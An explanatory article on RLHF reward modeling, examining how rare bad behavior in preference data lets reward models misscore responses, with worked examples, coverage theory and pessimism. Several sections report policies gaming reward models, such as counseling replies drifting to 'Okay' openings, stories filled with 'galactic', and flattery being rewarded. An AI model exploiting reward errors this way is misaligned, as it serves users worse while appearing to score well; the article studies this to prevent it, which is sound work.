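# How much coverage of bad behavior a preference dataset needs for reliable reward signals

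## Why does it matter which bad behavior a preference dataset contains?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. They fit a second model, the reward model, to these pairs so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model a policy in this last step, meaning a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt.

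Labelers see a small sample of responses, but training relies on the reward model's scores for many others. Bad behavior here means any response that the intended judge would rank low. If the sample contains few examples of some bad behavior, the score for that behavior is partly a guess. A guess that is too low has little effect, since training steers away from low scores anyway, but one that is too high moves the policy toward the bad behavior.

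### One preference pair, from sampling to training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, discusses a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioned that the office could have changed hands and advised checking a recent source. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't record whether the right name, the caution or the extra length led to that choice, and a reward model that had only learned to favor long, careful answers would still fit this pair.

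PRISM's two responses came from different models. A developer improving its own model would rather sample both from that model or a close relative, typically the version before reward training, called the reference policy. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that models differ in the patterns of their text, and that labels on a close relative's text are more robust where training will rely on them. The labeler often marks a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers commonly reduce to which response was preferred. Lambert adds that the chosen response only had to beat the alternative, so both may be wrong.

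To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable:

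$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $i$ counts through them, and $\hat r$ is the fitted reward model. In practice $\hat r$ is itself a pretrained language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

Policy training then maximizes the score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

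$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. KL regularization is used because the policy would otherwise end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

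The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Some arithmetic on this formula explains most of the worry about rare bad behavior. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reward model mistakenly puts a bad response one point above a good one. At the optimum the odds of the bad response against the good one rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A failure that the reference policy produced once for every 22,000 good answers would become as common as the good answers. A dataset of ordinary samples might contain one example of it, or none. (Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which softens the figure but not the direction.)

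### Scores mean something only by comparison

The labels and the likelihood depend only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the fit nor the trained policy, where $Z(x)$ absorbs the shift. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how an Amazon team trained an open model, reports one reward model's scores on several public preference datasets. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a set of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged −4.23, while the rejected responses in a set from the Arena website averaged 12.08. These averages don't show that HH-RLHF's preferred responses are worse than Arena's rejected ones, because the two sets of scores share no zero point.

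Missing comparisons can make reward scores unreliable, though the lack of a fixed zero point does no harm by itself. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, gives the condition for a fixed list of items. If a line joins every two items that someone has compared, the lines must connect the whole list before the data can determine the scores, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them. Language models keep producing new text, so no such list exists, and the reward model has to rely on judgments of similar text. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

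Suppose every request for bomb-making instructions in a preference dataset comes with two refusals, one curt and one kind. A reward model can learn from the labels that the kind refusal is better, but not how either refusal compares with giving the instructions. It will still score a response that gives the instructions, and that score may be right, but it will depend on what the model generalizes from other prompts and from its pretraining.

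### Where developers still use preference reward models

Reward models trained on preferences have become less common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a shift toward verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without any reward model, because every prompt allowed such a check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that no program can check, and instead using written rubrics with the policy itself as the judge.

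Rubrics also have gaps, because they reward only what their writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counseling and fiction, where much of what people want is hard to list. Chang and colleagues kept a preference reward model for the last of their eight training stages, to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. They put it last because it is the easiest of their rewards to game, and a short final stage limits how much training relies on it.

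Other developers combine approaches. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation instead of just giving a number, trained on human preferences and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) added newly collected preference data and averaged scores across rubrics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists adversarial testing and choosing between responses among its crowd workers' tasks. Outsiders can seldom inspect the resulting data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

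### Coverage of prompts and coverage of responses

Coverage is how well the labeled data represent the responses that a given policy produces, so the same dataset can cover the reference policy almost perfectly and the trained policy badly.

Poor coverage has two sources. The prompts that users send may differ from those in the dataset, and the trained policy's responses may differ from those that labelers saw. Tang, Chen and He (2026) separate the two mathematically in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and prove that the overall mismatch is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. Theorists call numbers of this general type concentrability coefficients. The dataset in the bomb-making example above covers the prompts well but contains almost none of the responses that matter. The reverse happens when labelers mark down flattery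 in replies about short stories and the policy later flatters a user who describes chest pain. Collecting harder prompts helps with the flattery problem, but it doesn't help with the bomb-making problem if the model keeps refusing.

Suppose response coverage is so poor that one style of answer makes up one in a thousand labeled responses but half of the trained policy's responses. The reward model's errors on that style then count 500 times as heavily in its average error over the policy's responses as in its average error over the labeled data.

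### Three kinds of bad behavior

When most people think of bad behavior, they think first of harmful content, such as instructions for violence, abuse, or help with fraud. Labelers can usually recognize it, but examples are scarce because a reasonably well-behaved reference policy seldom produces any. Chang and colleagues note that none of the stages before their last one explicitly evaluated final answers for harmful or incoherent content. For the last stage, they took prompts from HH-RLHF and scores from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The stage's training signal about harm therefore depended heavily on pairs that other people had chosen earlier.

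Plausible but poor answers are a different problem. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score kept rising over 200 steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Reward rising while quality falls is called overoptimization. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" also rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In a parallel run on fiction, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the outside benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

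Baldo and colleagues point out that a single reply beginning with "Okay" is fine. The problem is starting many replies that way, and a labeler looking at a single pair cannot see the repetition. So some bad behavior of this sort would go unlabeled even if the dataset contained it, at least when people judge responses one pair at a time.

A reward model may also have to score text unlike anything in its preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes how optimization can arrive at styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare among the labeled responses, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Good accuracy on familiar text is little evidence that it will extrapolate well. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) draws this point from earlier work, in which reward models that shared training data behaved very differently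 on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can list harms and commission examples of each, but they can't do the same for strange text because there is too much of it and most of it will never come up.

These categories overlap. A galactic story, for example, is a poor answer, and by the end of training it may also be quite unlike any story the labelers read. The distinction still matters for cost, because asking people to elicit bad behavior works for harmful content but may be useless for a verbal habit that nobody anticipated.

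### What "reliable" means, and why more labels may not be enough

From here on, a reward model is reliable if it ranks responses as the intended judge would on the distribution that optimization reaches. That distribution may be far from the one labelers saw. The definition is based on ranking because, in the exact solution above, training shifts the odds between any two responses toward the one with the higher score. If the ranking is correct, the shift is in the right direction, though the size of the score gap still affects how far the policy moves.

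The distribution of the final policy's responses depends on the reward model. Developers cannot sample those responses for a test until they have trained the policy, and if they then repair the reward model and retrain, the responses change. A low error on held-out pairs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites a result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall against the best available policy.

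Labels can also be wrong. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes errors that come from the limits of human judgment from errors the reward model makes in generalizing. More careful labelers help with errors of judgment, while coverage mainly affects errors of generalization. The question is how much bad behavior, and of what kinds, the preference pairs must contain before the reward model is reliable.

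Tang and colleagues show why collecting more pairs is only a partial solution. More labels can improve the fit on the labeled distribution, while labeling responses closer to the trained policy's own reduces the mismatch between that distribution and the policy's. They don't derive how many labels either improvement requires. Rare failures are hard to capture by collecting more pairs. If the reference policy shows some failure once in a million responses, 100,000 pairs contain 200,000 responses and, on average, 0.2 examples of it. A million pairs would contain two on average. Deliberate sampling, which means generating the failure on purpose so that people can label it, could supply hundreds of examples for a fraction of the money, provided someone knows what to generate.

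The required number may be small. A reward model starts as a language model that has already been trained on a lot of text about bad behavior, so it may need few further examples. The *DeepSeek-V4* team reports that its judge needed only a minimal set of diverse human annotations because the model could use reasoning to judge responses on new tasks. The training method can also help, either through pessimism (scoring a response by a low estimate that is consistent with the data) or through a larger $\beta$. But a $\beta$ large enough to keep a one-in-a-million failure rare also holds back good answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

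## How can a reward model look accurate and still reward bad behavior?

Suppose a reference policy answers a prompt with a good response with probability 0.4, a mediocre one with probability 0.5999 and a bad one with probability 0.0001. Their true rewards, the scores the intended judge would give, are 1, 0 and −5. A developer samples 5,000 preference pairs from this policy, or 10,000 responses. On average, one of these will be bad, but the chance of getting none is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37 percent.

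If the data contains no bad responses, the labels don't limit the bad type's score. For example, the fitted reward model could score the good and mediocre types correctly, at 1 and 0, and score the bad type at 3.

### An error too rare to show up in testing

The developer now tests the reward model on fresh pairs from the same reference policy. Only about 0.02 percent of these pairs contain a bad response, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. With 5,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.7 points, more than thirty times the drop. Even a perfect reward model would match only about 61 percent of the labels, because about half the pairs contain two responses of the same type and labelers sometimes prefer a mediocre response to a good one. Real tests are noisy too. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of practical Bradley-Terry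 reward models at around 70 percent in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*.

For policy training, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies each type's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 1$, the three products are 1.087, 0.600 and 0.002, so the bad type makes up about 0.12 percent of responses. At $\beta = 0.2$, they are 59.4, 0.6 and 326.9, so the bad type makes up about 84.5 percent.

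| Policy | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average score from reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.01% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 64.4% | 35.5% | 0.12% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.5 | 82.2% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.3 | 80.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.2 | 15.3% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 2.69 | −4.07 |

Weakening the penalty improves the policy at first, but bad responses become more likely than good ones once $\beta$ falls below about 0.24, because the odds of a bad response against a good one are $0.00025\,e^{2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy is almost twice as good as the reference policy, so a developer might reasonably expect a little more optimization to improve it further. With a correct reward model, $\beta = 0.2$ would have given 99 percent good responses.

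Every row uses the same reward model. Accuracy here is the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the true rewards, counting only pairs whose two responses differ in type. The reward model's accuracy is 99.96 percent on pairs from the reference policy but 0.2 percent on pairs from the policy at $\beta = 0.2$.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, produced a milder version of this in a toy experiment. Points on a plane stood in for responses, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a small neural network. The reward model ranked points from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward rose and then dropped.

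### Does accuracy predict how training turns out?

A reward model's ranking accuracy only loosely predicts how much it improves the language model trained against it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced. They measured improvement with another reward model, which stood in for the true reward. They tried several versions of accuracy, and the rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

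The weak correlation fits the three-type example, but it isn't evidence that rare responses were the cause. When Shang and colleagues gave less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to produce, the prediction did not consistently improve. They infer that rare responses were not a main reason for the weak correlation in their experiments.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good policies. Policy performance dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in policy training. With different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't detect such a mismatch because it depends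 on which policy the reward model will score.

### Where the wrong score comes from

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which preference data can fail to identify the correct reward function. A reference policy has four possible responses, two of which each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Two candidate reward functions differ only on these rare responses. One gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. For large $n$, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both functions then fit the labels equally well, so a fitting procedure can return either.

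One example of the bad behavior may not be enough, because labelers sometimes prefer the worse response. In the three-type example, the gap in true reward is so wide that they would do this only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a single comparison would usually be right. With a gap of one point, the rate under the Bradley-Terry model is 27 percent. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies cases with three responses in which the data cover the best response well and include a single sample of a poor one. It proves that several methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs can go badly wrong when that one label favors the poor response, which happens with probability of at least about 10 percent in the paper's construction. A slightly flattering answer may therefore need more examples than a recipe for a bomb, because each label on it is less informative.

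A reward model can also give wrong scores no matter how much data it is trained on. Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model that cannot match the true reward everywhere, whatever its parameters. Fitting it to responses from the reference policy finds the best parameters for those responses, but they generally won't be the best parameters for the trained policy's responses. More pairs from the reference policy only give a more precise estimate of the same parameters, so they don't fix this mismatch.

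### From error on the data to error under the new policy

A short derivation connects the two. Fix a prompt, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of labeled responses, $\pi$ the trained policy and $r^*$ the true reward. Write $e(y) = |\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|$ for the reward model's error on response $y$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e].$$

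The reward model's error under the new policy is at most its error on the data times a factor for how far the policy's distribution differs from the data's. Statisticians call this argument a change of measure.

In the example, the error is 8 points on the bad type and zero elsewhere, so the average error on the data is 0.0008. At $\beta = 0.2$ the largest ratio is $0.845/0.0001 = 8{,}450$. The product is 6.76, which equals the difference between the reward model's average score of 2.69 and the true average of −4.07. A bound like this is often loose, but it is exact here because the whole error falls on the response with the largest ratio. Optimization makes this more likely, since the exact solution gives the largest ratio to whichever response has the highest score.

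Scoring a bad response too high does much less damage if the score is still below the policy's average. If the reward model had scored the bad type at −1, the score would still have been four points too high, but the policy would have moved away from bad responses and the ratio for them would have shrunk. Shang and colleagues call such an error benign when the poor response scores below the policy's average score from the reward model at the start of training.

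The first steps of the derivation are equalities, so they suggest a repair. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the original labels, weighting each pair by the product of its two ratios. In the example, this does nothing when the data contain no bad response, and when they contain one, a single label gets an enormous weight. Such weights make estimates very noisy, so in their language-model experiments the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn even a weight of $e^{50}$ into about 1.05. The method raised win rates, but the weights may account for only part of the gain. In a test with one run per setting, ordinary training won 59.6 percent of comparisons with reference summaries. Changing only the KL penalty, by measuring it from a more recent policy, raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent.

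### Concentrability coefficients

The factor in the bound is the simplest concentrability coefficient, the maximum density ratio:

$$C_\infty^{\pi} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

One response that the data almost never contain can make it huge, even if the policy seldom gives that response either. An average is more forgiving. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the same sum gives

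$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Huang and colleagues use this average ratio, with the reference policy as $\mu$. At $\beta = 1$ the example has a maximum ratio of 11.9 but an average ratio of 1.26, because the policy gives the bad response about once in 840 tries.

For a policy that always gives the same type of response, both coefficients equal one divided by that type's probability in the data. "Always good" has a coefficient of $1/0.4 = 2.5$ and "always bad" has $1/0.0001 = 10{,}000$. The same dataset therefore covers the first policy very well and the second very poorly, and which of these values matters depends on the theorem.

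These forms treat the reward model's error as a property of single responses. Preference labels only determine differences in score, so Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient for pairs. Write $\Delta_r(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$ for the lead that reward function $r$ gives to $y$ over $y'$. For a single prompt, their definition becomes

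$$C_r(\mathcal{G},\pi,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\;y'\sim\mu_1}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of reward functions that the reward model could represent, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of the first and second response in each labeled pair, and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed distribution to compare the policy with. The denominator is the typical error in the leads on labeled pairs. The numerator is the average error in the policy's lead over $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ allows, so it measures how badly a reward model could misjudge the policy while doing well on the data. (As written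 it counts underrating. If $\mathcal{G}$ allows errors in both directions, overrating gives the same number.)

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every way of scoring the three types in the example, and all the data distributions equal the reference policy, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(C^{\pi}-1)/2}$. This is about 0.87 for "always good" and 71 for "always bad". Zhan and colleagues show that if $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $\mu_1$, their coefficient is never more than the square root of the maximum density ratio. Here that bound is 1.6 for "always good" and 100 for "always bad". The coefficient can be far smaller if $\mathcal{G}$ is restricted.

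### How large the ratios get in real training

Ye and colleagues cite an average density ratio above $\exp(25)$, about 72 billion, from a training run that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. A ratio this large explains why theorists doubt that a fixed dataset can cover a trained language model. Ye and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two chat models from Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

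KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so by Jensen's inequality the average ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For the two Gemma models, it is at least $e^{456}$. More recently, Ackermann and colleagues plotted summarization runs on a KL scale reaching 80. A divergence of 40 would imply an average ratio of at least $e^{40}$. These runs are not typical, because their method lets the policy drift further from its starting point than ordinary training does.

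In theory, the exact KL-regularized solution also can't have a ratio above $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of possible scores (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*). With a range of 3 and $\beta = 0.2$, this cap is about 3.3 million, which would be too high to help in the three-type example.

Numbers like $e^{25}$ sound worse than they are because they refer to exact texts. In a response of 250 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time), a ratio of $e^{25}$ requires each token to be only about 10 percent more likely than before. A policy could reach that ratio by becoming a bit more formal. Zhan and colleagues prove that a ratio of at most $C$ at every step can compound to $C^H$ over $H$ steps. They also prove that good coverage of the individual steps is not enough in general when labelers judge whole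 responses.

### Coverage of features instead of exact texts

A reward model doesn't learn about each text separately. If two responses look alike to it, a label on one changes the score of the other. The simplest way to express this is to describe each response by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(y)$, and to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Zhan and colleagues give the coefficient that Zhu and colleagues used for this case:

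$$C_{\mathrm{lin}} = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\phi(y)-\phi(y')\big]\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_i')\big)\big(\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_i')\big)^{\top}$$

where $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$ and the sum runs over the labeled pairs. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the directions in which labeled responses differed from each other. The coefficient is small if the policy differs from $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in directions that labelers compared often. This is feature coverage, and it is a weaker demand than a small density ratio because the data need not contain the policy's own responses.

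In the earlier dataset with no bad responses, the coefficient for "always bad" is infinite if the reward model must learn a separate score for each type. The coefficient falls to about 7.8 if the model instead has a single feature that measures quality, with values of 1 for good responses, 0 for mediocre ones and −5 for bad ones. Comparisons between good and mediocre responses show how steeply the reward rises with quality, and the same slope gives the right score for bad responses, even though no labeler saw one.

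Suppose instead that the single feature measures how confident and thorough a response sounds, with values of 1 for good responses, 0 for mediocre ones and 3 for bad ones. Good responses still beat mediocre ones by the same margin, so the reward model learns the same slope and scores the bad type at 3, the same error as in the example. The coefficient is now about 3.8, so coverage looks better than it did with the right feature. But the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features is false here. Zhan and colleagues make a similar assumption, that $\mathcal{G}$ contains the true reward, and computing a coefficient from the data can't show whether it holds.

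### Whether training reaches the rare response

The table shows the result of training to the exact optimum, but training may stop well before that. Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train the policy, sample responses and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Each response's effect on its own probability is proportional to how often the policy already produces it. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect the policy within a limited training time. The guarantee is narrow because the highest starting probability it covers shrinks exponentially with training time. A starting probability of 0.0001 would exceed that limit before the policy in the example had moved much.

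Another of their theorems describes a stronger protection. If responses share no features and the top-scoring one starts out rare enough, training first concentrates on a more common response with a middling score and can then stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Shang and colleagues present this as an obstacle because the developer normally wants the top-scoring response. In the three-type example, the top-scoring response is the bad one, so the policy would stall on good responses, which is desirable. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

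It also depends on the bad response sharing no features with the good one. Shang and colleagues find that when the two responses' features overlap, the more common response doesn't necessarily hold training back. In the extreme case, where training could only adjust how strongly the policy favors the confident-sounding feature, every step toward good responses would also make bad ones more likely, and the policy would pass through the rows of the table in order. A rare failure that shares no features with good answers may therefore stay rare for a whole training run, whatever its score. An exaggerated version of something labelers like, such as reassurance that turns into flattery, is a more serious risk at the same starting frequency.

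## When does theory say the data must contain bad behavior?

The data must cover every bad behavior the policy could reach if training uses the reward estimates as they stand, because any of those behaviors might have too high an estimate by accident. Theorists call this requirement all-policy coverage. If training instead uses deliberately low estimates wherever data are thin, an approach called pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage.

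Most of the results come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn a policy from a fixed dataset. The field usually deals with robots and games, where a policy takes many steps and the data include a numerical reward for each one. Answering a prompt is a special case in which the whole response counts as one step.

### Using reward estimates as they stand

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) analyzes a standard method that fits value estimates by regression and then picks the action with the highest estimate. It assumes that, for some constant $C$, no policy can make any pair of situation and action more than $C$ times as likely as it is in the data. The number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy then grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$.

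In the earlier three-response example, $C$ is 10,000, the coefficient of "always bad". The coefficient of "always good" is 2.5, so the number of samples in the theorem is 4,000 times larger when covering every policy than when covering "always good" alone.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) argues that this requirement is unreasonable. If there are two actions and the good one is common in the data, finding a good policy should be easy, but the theorem still needs a $C$ large enough for the policies that pick the bad one.

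No dataset can keep $C$ small if coverage is measured over exact texts. If $M$ different responses are possible, at least one has a probability of $1/M$ or less in the data, so $C$ is at least $M$, which is enormous even for one-sentence answers. The KL penalty weakens the requirement by ruling out the most extreme policies. Shared features also weaken it, because a label on one response then informs the scores of others with the same features. The data still have to include information about every kind of response that training could reach.

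Picking the action with the highest average reward can fail when the data contain too few tries of bad actions, so the requirement does not only reflect a weak proof. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. In their illustration, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain a single try of a poor action and it happened to give 1, that action has the highest average. They prove that for any dataset of at least 500 samples there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91 percent of the data, yet picking the highest average loses almost 0.3 points in expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

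### How pessimism removes the requirement

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average before comparing them. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\Gamma(y) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(y)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses, $N(y)$ is the number of labels on response $y$, and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. A response with no labels gets a penalty of 1, the whole range. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, and it makes the penalized score a lower confidence bound.

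A short calculation shows why the bad responses then drop out. Let $s(y)$ be the score that training uses, $\hat y$ the response with the highest score, and $y_g$ a good response to measure it against. The loss from choosing $\hat y$ is

$$r^*(y_g) - r^*(\hat y) = \big[r^*(y_g) - s(y_g)\big] + \big[s(y_g) - s(\hat y)\big] + \big[s(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat y$ has the highest score. The last bracket says how much the score overrates the chosen response. An ordinary learner can only keep it small by having accurate scores for every response that might come out on top. Now set $s(y) = \hat r(y) - \Gamma(y)$, with a penalty at least as large as the error in $\hat r(y)$. No response is overrated any longer, so the last bracket is zero or negative too, and what remains is

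$$r^*(y_g) - r^*(\hat y) \;\le\; r^*(y_g) - \hat r(y_g) + \Gamma(y_g) \;\le\; 2\,\Gamma(y_g).$$

Only the penalty on the good response is left. If the good response has probability $1/C_g$ in the data and there are $N$ labeled responses, Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this penalty into a bound of $2\sqrt{C_g \log(2A/\delta)/N}$, which holds with high probability once $N$ is large enough. The bound doesn't include the bad response's coefficient, which is 10,000 in the example.

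*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the same for policies that take many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the good policy's path. It calls the overrating of the chosen action "spurious correlation", because the choice and the error depend on the same data. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true reward of zero, and each has one label with a standard error of 1. An ordinary learner picks the response with the highest estimate, which will average about 3.2.

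To apply the penalty to the three-response example, suppose for now that labelers give each response a numerical reward. The rewards range from −5 to 3, so the penalties are 8 times as large as they would be for a 1-point range. The dataset below has 10,000 responses, none of them bad, and $\delta$ is 0.01.

| Type | Labels | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
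| Good | 4,000 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 6,000 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −5 |

Rashidinejad and colleagues would also reset the estimate for the unlabeled type to the bottom of the range, but that changes nothing here. Training at $\beta = 0.2$ led to bad responses 84.5 percent of the time with the original estimates. With the pessimistic scores, it led to good responses 98.8 percent of the time, almost the same as with a perfect reward model. One labeled example of the bad type wouldn't change this, because the formula's penalty for a single label is 14.3, which is more than the whole range.

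### From numerical rewards to preference pairs

Preference labels only determine leads of one response over another, so the argument needs some adjustment. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, carried it over for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They also built a small example in which the usual maximum-likelihood fit fails. It has four responses and two features that matter. The features are abstract in the original, but flattery and a worked example would fit:

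| Response | Flattery | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with example | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Flattering, no example | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Plain, no example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with example | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ pairs compare the two flattering responses with each other. The last pair compares the flattering response without an example with the plain one. This single label has a 27 percent chance of favoring flattery. If it does, the fitted reward model gives flattery a positive weight, and a flattering response usually scores highest. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because there is still only one label on flattery. Zhu and colleagues prove an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

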